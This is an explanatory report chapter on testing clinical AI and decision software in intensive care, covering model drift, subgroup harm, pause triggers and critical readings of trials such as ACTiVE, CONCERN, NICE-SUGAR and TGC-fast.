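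Model drift means that a model's advice gets worse over time although its software has not changed. The inputs may change, for example because a hospital buys fingertip sensors that read two points higher or a bad flu season fills the ICU with younger patients. The same inputs may also come to mean something different. If doctors adopt a sedative that slows the heart, a heart rate of 80 no longer indicates the kind of patient it did in the training data. Heart rate was among the inputs that most influenced the 2024 oxygen model.

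Investigators can detect changed inputs by comparing each month's patients with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts patients into bands:

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b)

Here b is the share of patients in a band in the training data, a is the share now, and the sum runs over all the bands. Suppose 30 per cent of the training patients had a slow heart rate, 40 per cent a medium one and 30 per cent a fast one, and the shares are now 15, 35 and 50 per cent. The index is then 0.21. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

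The index cannot show whether the advice has become worse. A gradual change across all hospitals probably reflects a change in the patients, while a jump at one hospital on one day suggests new equipment or a different unit of measurement. A change in the mix of recommendations is another warning. If the model recommended the lower target for a third of patients in the first six months and now recommends it for half, someone should find out why.

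Changes in what the inputs mean are much harder to detect. The review *Precision medicine in sepsis* lists calibration drift, in which forecasts gradually stop matching outcomes, as one problem of using AI in practice. Staff can check for this drift in a model that predicts deaths, but the oxygen model predicts treatment effects, and only comparing randomised groups can show whether those predictions are still accurate.

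### Harm hidden in an average

The committee also needs results by hospital and by ethnic group, although these subgroups are small. With 240 patients per group in each of 50 ICUs, the two groups' death rates at a single ICU would have to differ by more than 12 percentage points to cross a boundary of three standard errors. If the committee used two standard errors instead, two or three of the 50 ICUs would cross it by chance alone.

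A trial of kidney-injury alerts shows why these comparisons matter and how hard they are to interpret. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals, about a third of them in an ICU. For half of the patients, a warning popped up when a clinician opened the record. The software applied a fixed rule to blood tests, without machine learning, and the warning gave no advice specific to the patient. The ethics boards considered the trial minimal risk and waived consent.

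Deaths within 14 days were the same in both groups overall, but not within each kind of hospital.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals (5,265 patients) | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals (765 patients) | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

The monitoring board's threshold for stopping the trial was P ≤ 0.001 for benefit and P ≤ 0.005 for harm. Its only formal interim analysis, halfway through recruitment, did not separate teaching from non-teaching hospitals. Separating them might not have helped, even though the final P value for deaths in the non-teaching hospitals was 0.003. With half as many patients, the same difference would have given a P value of about 0.04, well above the threshold for harm.

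Wilson and colleagues consider chance an unlikely explanation for the result but cannot rule it out. In the two years before the trial, 8.6 per cent of similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died, the same as in the control group, so the control group's death rate was not unusually low. But they found no mechanism, and extra fluids, other drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. Before the alerts began at the two sites, they had planned to compare hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. They call the finding hypothesis-generating and say it is premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

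That caution is right, because six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, which makes a striking split easier to find than its P value suggests. The test of whether the effect on deaths differed between the two kinds of hospital gave P = 0.001. Multiplying by 31, a deliberately harsh correction, gives about 0.03, which is suggestive but far from proof. Wilson and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect".

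In later research, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no reduction in deaths with the alerts, though kidney injury was less likely to get worse. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, but results from randomised trials were less favourable.

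An AI trial can prepare for this problem by naming a few comparisons in advance, such as large hospitals against small ones, or Māori patients against others. The committee would see these comparisons at every review. A difference of two standard errors would prompt an investigation but would not stop the trial, because with several comparisons some will reach that level by chance.

### Pausing the AI and returning to usual care

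Investigators have to decide before the trial what would make them switch off the AI, because that decision is hard to weigh calmly during an emergency. The thresholds below are examples, and a pilot would show which are realistic.

| Signal | Possible trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Advice outside the permitted range | A single case | Switch the advice off in every ICU |
| Missing or wrong inputs | More than 5% of recommendations at one ICU in a week | Switch it off at that ICU |
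| Input drift | Index above 0.25 for an important input | Investigate within days, and switch it off if nobody can explain the change |
| Dangerous oxygen levels | Twice the rate in control patients | Urgent committee review |
| Deaths in a planned subgroup | Two standard errors | Extra analysis with the latest data |
| Deaths overall | The harm boundary | Committee advises stopping |

A committee may need days to meet, so someone on call must be able to switch the advice off within minutes. That person can act on technical faults without knowing how many patients have died in each group. Any doctor should also be able to switch it off for a single patient. In a stepped-wedge trial, the investigators have the milder option of delaying the model's introduction in the next group of ICUs while those already using it continue.

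When the advice stops, the screen should show that no recommendation is available, because an old recommendation left on display looks like a current one. Staff then need a list of every patient whose treatment still follows the model, and a doctor has to reassess each of them, starting with the least stable. For an oxygen target, that means choosing a new range under the hospital's usual practice. A closed-loop device has to sound an alarm and deliver a safe preset oxygen flow until a nurse takes control. Pausing the advice doesn't help a patient if staff have already acted on it and can't undo the decision, so a model that advises on removing breathing tubes needs stricter triggers for pausing than one that advises on oxygen.

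Each ICU should rehearse the switch to care without the model before it enrols its first patient. The rehearsal would show how long staff take to reassess every patient and whether the night shift has enough people to do it. ICUs that have used the model for a year should repeat the rehearsal, because by then some staff may never have set a target without the model.

During a pause, the model can keep running in silent mode so that developers can look for the fault. Patients stay in their original groups for the analysis, and the investigators record when the advice stopped and started at each ICU. The advice can restart only after the fault has been explained, the correction has passed the earlier checks, and both the committee and the ethics committee have agreed. If the developers can't find the cause by a deadline set in the protocol, the advice stays off. The investigators should still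 follow every enrolled patient to the end, because those outcomes are the best evidence of whether the model caused harm.

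## Reading the results: what completed trials have shown

Few trials of AI or other decision software in intensive care have published results. Munoz and colleagues found ten randomised trials in adult ICUs. Only two reported fewer deaths, but eight showed improvement in at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol.

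Improvements in process are easier to find partly because trials can test for more of them. If a trial tests ten unrelated process measures, it has about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one significant improvement even if the software does nothing. Eight out of ten trials found one, which is more than luck would usually produce, so the software probably did change care in most of them. Some of these changes are worthwhile even if they save no lives. For example, Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) describes a trial in nine Dutch ICUs of drug-safety software adapted to intensive care. Staff gave fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients left the ICU sooner.

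Munoz and colleagues also found that many trials did not fully report where the training data came from, which version of the algorithm was used, or how staff responded to its output, although reporting guidelines include all three. If nobody recorded how staff responded, a finding of no benefit could mean either that the algorithm was wrong or that staff ignored it.

### The two trials with fewer deaths

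The review almost certainly refers to two published trials, one of a sepsis prediction model and one of a machine-learning early-warning system, because its descriptions closely match them.

The sepsis trial enrolled 142 patients in two ICUs in San Francisco between December 2016 and February 2017. Every hour, a model used vital signs, age and any available laboratory results to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score passed 80 for a patient in the AI group, the system telephoned the nurse in charge, who began the hospital's usual assessment for sepsis. The call included no advice on treatment. An older, rule-based sepsis detector monitored both groups. In the control group, 16 of 75 patients died in hospital, compared with 6 of 67 in the AI group.

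The death rate fell by 12.4 percentage points, or more than half, with an intervention that consisted of a telephone call, but the evidence for this effect is weak. The trial used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the hoped-for direction and so give about half the usual P value. The primary outcome, length of stay in hospital, fell from 13.0 to 10.3 days with P = 0.042. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For deaths, an exact two-tailed test on the counts gives about 0.06.

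The published death rates imply that eight of the 20 control patients with a recorded diagnosis of sepsis died, compared with three of the 22 in the AI group. This difference accounts for only half of the ten-death gap between the groups. The other half came from patients with no such diagnosis, whom a sepsis alert had little opportunity to help unless early treatment kept some of them from being diagnosed.

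With about 70 patients per group and this death rate, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is around 19 percentage points. If the true benefit were three points, the trial could have reached significance only by overestimating it several times over. Two employees of the company that developed the model did the statistical analysis, and staff knew a patient was in the AI group when they received the telephone alert. A hospital shouldn't expect the alert to halve its death rate, but the alert may still have helped. Among patients who received antibiotics, those in the AI group got them 2.8 hours earlier on average, which could plausibly help someone with sepsis.

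The other trial is far larger. Its system, CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), relies more on when and how often nurses check a patient than on abnormal measurements, because worried nurses check more often and at different times. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model turns this pattern in the records into an hourly risk score. Liu, who summarised the trial for JournalFeed, describes the display as green, yellow or red. The whole team can therefore see a concern that a nurse may already have had.

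The investigators randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95 per cent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu reports a 35.6 per cent reduction in the instantaneous risk of death, a measure that accounts for how long patients stayed.

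If the investigators had randomised individual patients, a difference of that size would be more than five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. But they randomised units, so the result depends on how evenly the sicker units were split between the two groups. A unit for gravely ill patients can have many times the death rate of a surgical ward, so a few extra such units in the control group could produce part of the gap. Still, this is much better evidence than the sepsis trial provides.

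The CONCERN trial's implications for intensive care are less clear. In trials of patients on life support, between a fifth and a third usually die. CONCERN's death rate was below 1 per cent, so most of its patients were on ordinary wards, where a warning can bring help that an ICU patient already has. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, also lists unexpected transfers to the ICU among the bad outcomes the trial aimed to reduce. This measure is doubtful because a good warning may save a patient by getting them to the ICU sooner.

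If CONCERN is one of the ten trials, it accounts for about three-fifths of the review's 100,000 patients, leaving around 40,000 across the other nine. Of those nine, only the San Francisco trial reported fewer deaths, and it had 22 deaths in total.

### How the ACTiVE ventilator chose its settings

ACTiVE tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop ventilation mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. According to the trial's protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), staff first enter the patient's sex and measured height. They connect a fingertip oxygen sensor and a sensor for carbon dioxide in the breath, and select a lung or brain condition if the patient has one. The Bottom Line lists the starting targets, which staff could override at any time.

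| Condition | Carbon dioxide in exhaled breath (mmHg) | Oxygen saturation |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 35–45 | 92–96% |
| Severe lung inflammation (ARDS) | Not listed | 88–94% |
| Long-term high carbon dioxide | 45–55 | Not listed |
| Brain injury | About 35 | 95–99% |

According to *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, the ventilator then adjusts four settings from breath to breath: the size of each breath, the number of breaths a minute, the share of oxygen in the gas, and the pressure that stops the lungs from collapsing between breaths. If carbon dioxide rises above its target range, the machine moves more air each minute, using formulas to find the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work. If oxygen saturation falls below its target range, the machine raises the oxygen, the pressure or both. Staff can restrict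 these adjustments. In the heart-surgery trial described in *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, the oxygen could not go below 30 per cent and the pressure had to stay between 5 and 12 centimetres of water.

A closed-loop system depends on accurate sensor readings, so ACTiVE's staff adjusted the targets once they had the first arterial blood sample. The POSITiVE II protocol specifies that staff shift the target to compensate if carbon dioxide levels in the blood and breath differ by 5 mmHg or more.

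As the patient recovers, the ventilator gradually reduces its support and checks for unaided breaths. It restores the earlier level if breathing slows too much or oxygen saturation drops. It can also test whether the patient is ready to breathe alone. It can't remove the breathing tube, and in ACTiVE the doctor decided when to do that.

Nothing in these descriptions suggests that the ventilator learned its rules from patient records, so ACTiVE is evidence about automatic control of life support, and only indirectly about machine learning.

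### What ACTiVE found

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 adults in seven Dutch and Swiss ICUs. The investigators enrolled patients between October 2020 and June 2025, within an hour of starting ventilation, if they were expected to need it for at least a day. They excluded about a fifth of the patients they had randomised because consent was lacking.

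| Outcome | Closed-loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days, median | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe low oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The median number of ventilator-free days was slightly higher with the closed-loop system, but nothing else in the primary result suggests a benefit. The odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.77 to 1.06), which apparently favors the comparison group. Survivors in the closed-loop group also spent slightly longer on the ventilator, and slightly more patients in that group died. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

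The results in the last two rows look better, but neither was significant after the investigators corrected for testing many outcomes. Severe low oxygen was about a quarter less common in the closed-loop group, and fewer patients in that group needed rescue treatments, mainly being turned face down. Both differences were significant before the correction.

The differences may be real despite the correction. A machine that responds at every breath could well prevent some drops in oxygen that a nurse would get to only minutes later. The closed-loop group also spent less time in what the investigators had defined as a critical zone of ventilation, though only 13 per cent of patients had enough data for that comparison. If the reduction in severe low oxygen was real and one in ten such episodes leads to a death, the machine would save about one life in every 200 patients. But ACTiVE needed a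 difference of about eight deaths per 100 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### What a well-run control group does

Earlier trials of closed-loop ventilation had much better results than ACTiVE. In a meta-analysis of 62 randomised trials with about 5,000 patients, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, automated weaning shortened ventilation by 1.7 days and ICU stays by 1.6 days compared with usual care. ACTiVE's result for survivors is incompatible with a 1.7-day reduction in ventilation, because the interval ran from no difference to 1.4 days longer on the ventilator.

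The care in the control group probably explains much of the contrast. ACTiVE's control patients got small breaths and limited pressures to protect their lungs. Their oxygen target was 92 to 96 per cent, the same one the machine used for most patients. Staff checked three times a day whether patients could do more of the breathing themselves, and both groups had the same criteria for removing the tube. According to NEJM Clinician, most of the earlier trials were small or took place in ICUs where practice varied. Reducing support automatically adds little when staff already check every eight hours, though it can help a lot in ICUs where they often forget.

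ACTiVE's comparison is fair, but it shows only that closed-loop ventilation did not beat attentive staff with a good protocol. The Bottom Line reasonably suggests that an ICU with one nurse for several ventilated patients might still benefit, but the evidence would have to come from a trial in such ICUs. Inexperience with the machine is unlikely to explain the result, because the participating hospitals already used the closed-loop mode, and 9 per cent of patients in one group and 4 per cent in the other were on it when they were randomised.

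If a trial of AI advice reports a large benefit over usual care, a reader should check how the control patients were treated before crediting the algorithm, because a checklist might have provided some of the same benefit.

ACTiVE may also have been slightly too small to reliably detect the gain it was designed to find, 1.5 ventilator-free days. Botta and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 9 days, but more than a third of the patients died and scored zero, so the true value was probably nearer 12. If so, the trial could reliably detect only gains of about 1.9 days or more.

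### Why no difference doesn't mean equally safe

Several sources have claimed more than the ACTiVE trial's data support. Thomas (2026), in *Critical Care Trials 2026*, a round-up of the year's results, calls the closed-loop ventilator safe, and The Bottom Line says the trial establishes its safety. PubMed labels ACTiVE an equivalence trial.

An equivalence trial sets in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then enrols enough patients to rule out anything larger. Botta and colleagues describe ACTiVE as a superiority trial, which is designed to find a benefit. The observed difference in deaths was 0.7 per hundred patients, with a margin of error running from about five fewer deaths with the machine to about six more. The trial therefore can't exclude six more deaths per hundred patients, which would be a serious harm.

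At ACTiVE's death rate, ruling out even two extra deaths per hundred would take about 18,000 patients. EASiVENT, a similar trial in the United States, Switzerland and France, was to enrol at most 576, too few to narrow the uncertainty much.

A clinician could still fairly conclude that the ventilator is unlikely to be a hazard in ICUs like these. Staff could override it, an independent board reviewed complications every six months, and none of the specific harms that the investigators counted was more common with it. The trial found no sign of harm in 1,201 patients, which is much weaker than showing that the ventilator is safe.

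### Hitting the oxygen target

Automatic oxygen devices usually increase the time patients spend in the target oxygen range, which is the outcome their trials measure. In an early trial in emergency patients, L'Her and colleagues (2017) randomised 187 people who needed oxygen through a mask or nasal tube. A closed-loop device called FreeO2 controlled the oxygen flow for one group, and nurses adjusted it by hand for the other. Over three hours, patients in the FreeO2 group spent 81 per cent of the time in range, compared with 51 per cent in the manual group.

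The device clearly kept patients within the target oxygen saturation range better than busy nurses could. Most of the improvement came from avoiding excess oxygen, which staff in a crowded emergency department have little reason to notice because no alarm sounds and the patient looks well. A three-hour comparison in 187 people can't show whether the range was right for these patients, and therefore whether they were any better off. The large ICU trials of oxygen targets give a reason for caution, because they changed patients' saturation without changing the death rate.

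### Insulin: a target that did harm

Two very large insulin trials show what can happen when software steers patients towards a target that turns out to be wrong. Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those with the highest levels die more often. In 2001 a trial at a single Belgian hospital reported that using insulin to keep blood sugar in the normal range cut deaths in its surgical ICU from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. Hospitals around the world began to do the same.

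NICE-SUGAR, published in 2009, tested tight blood sugar control in 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals, mainly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Staff set insulin doses using an algorithm on the trial's website. One group had a target of 4.5 to 6.0 millimoles per litre, and the other got insulin only to keep blood sugar at or below 10. Average blood sugar was 6.4 in the tight group, slightly above its target range, and 8.0 in the other, within its limit.

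After 90 days, 27.5 per cent of patients assigned to tight blood sugar control had died, compared with 24.9 per cent of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8 per cent of the tight-control group and 0.5 per cent of the other, which may explain some of the extra deaths, though probably not all.

The software would have looked successful if judged by average blood sugar. A trial of ACTiVE's size would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting the harm, which is the best reason not to treat ACTiVE's result as evidence of safety.

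TGC-fast, published in 2023, tested whether tight blood sugar control would help patients if better software guided the insulin doses. The Belgian team behind the 2001 trial enrolled 9,230 patients. Nurses in the tight-control group followed a computer algorithm, LOGIC-Insulin, that recommended each dose and when to take the next measurement. Patients in the other group got insulin only if their blood sugar exceeded 11.9 mmol/L. The investigators also withheld early feeding through a vein, which raises blood sugar. They suspected that this feeding had made insulin look more useful in the 2001 trial than it was.

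The algorithm controlled blood sugar well. Median morning blood sugar was 5.9 mmol/L in the tight group and 7.8 in the other, and dangerously low readings occurred in only 1.0 per cent of the tight group, against 0.7 per cent of the other. But patients in the tight group left the ICU no sooner, and 10.5 per cent of them died within 90 days, compared with 10.1 per cent of the other group. Some secondary results, including the rate of severe kidney injury, were better in the tight group.

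Better dosing seems to have removed the harm without producing a benefit, although the comparison between the two trials isn't randomised, and they differed in their patients and in how staff fed them. The lesson for designers of AI systems is that even a huge improvement in engineering, like the one between 2009 and 2023, brings patients little benefit if it solves the wrong problem.

### Four questions for any result

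Treatment advice can save a life only if it changes what staff do, the new treatment changes something in the patient's body, and that change improves survival. Readers can check a trial's results for evidence of each step, and then consider which patients the results apply to.

*Did the advice change treatment?* If both groups received much the same care, a finding of no benefit is weak evidence about the algorithm. In ACTiVE, treatment clearly did change, since patients in the closed-loop group spent a median of 96 per cent of their ventilated hours in the assigned mode. For an advisory system, the share of recommendations that changed a doctor's plan is more informative than the share that doctors accepted.

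To show whether a treatment changed physiology, a trial should measure something the treatment ought to affect directly, such as oxygen saturation or blood sugar, in all the patients or a random sample of them. The extremes should be read along with the averages. In NICE-SUGAR, average blood sugar moved in the intended direction, but the number of dangerously low readings rose more than tenfold.

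The width of the confidence interval matters more than the P value in judging whether the change in physiology affected survival. TGC-fast and ACTiVE both found no significant difference in deaths, but only TGC-fast was precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than about one life saved per hundred patients. ACTiVE could not rule out a benefit of five per hundred, so it leaves the question mostly open. Treatments in intensive care often improve physiology without improving survival, whether or not they use AI. Thomas lists a 2026 trial, ImmunoSep, in which treatment chosen by blood tests improved organ function by the ninth day but did not reduce deaths.

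Sometimes survival changes but the earlier links are missing or too weak to explain it. Chance and bias then become more likely explanations, as with the sepsis alert, or with the kidney-injury alerts that preceded extra deaths at two hospitals without any change in care that accounted for them. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a less clear-cut case. Software read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and alerted doctors to those at high risk. Fewer patients in the alert group died within 90 days, and high-risk patients in that group received more intensive care, so the first link is present. But among high-risk patients, 0.2 per cent in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. The confidence interval for that reduction runs from 44 to 99 per cent, and such a wide interval usually means very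 few deaths. The investigators also say they don't fully know how the alert worked.

| Trial | Treatment changed? | Physiology changed? | Survival changed? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Probably; earlier antibiotics | Unclear | Fewer deaths, on weak evidence | 142 patients in two ICUs |
| CONCERN | Unclear; the system gives a warning only | Unclear | Fewer deaths | Mostly ward patients |
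| Heart-tracing alert | Yes, more intensive care | Unclear | Fewer deaths | Hospital patients, not an ICU trial |
| ACTiVE | Yes | Possibly; fewer severe drops in oxygen | No clear difference; wide interval | Ventilated adults in well-run ICUs |
| FreeO2 | Yes | Yes, more time in range | Too small to tell | Emergency patients without a breathing tube |
| NICE-SUGAR | Yes | Yes, with many more dangerous lows | More deaths | ICU patients in 42 hospitals |
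| TGC-fast | Yes | Yes | No difference; narrow interval | ICU patients not fed early through a vein |

ACTiVE excluded people with a body mass index above 40 and those with certain lung and nerve diseases, so its results don't show how the ventilator would manage them. The mix of patients it included matters just as much. Only about a third were on a ventilator because their lungs were failing. Another quarter had suffered a cardiac arrest and a further quarter had a neurological problem, and survival in these two groups depended largely on the state of the patients' brains. If the machine had given patients with failing lungs three extra ventilator-free days and done nothing for anyone else, the average gain would have been about one day, and ACTiVE would probably have missed it. The investigators compared several kinds of patient and found no sign that the effect varied, but a trial that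 could easily miss an average effect has very little chance of detecting a difference between subgroups.

When treatment advice is tailored to the individual, a subgroup analysis at the end of the paper isn't enough to answer this last question. A fall in average deaths in EXPRESS or REVOLUTION wouldn't by itself show that the model can distinguish between patients, so readers will need deaths in both groups broken down by what the model recommended and what the patient received.
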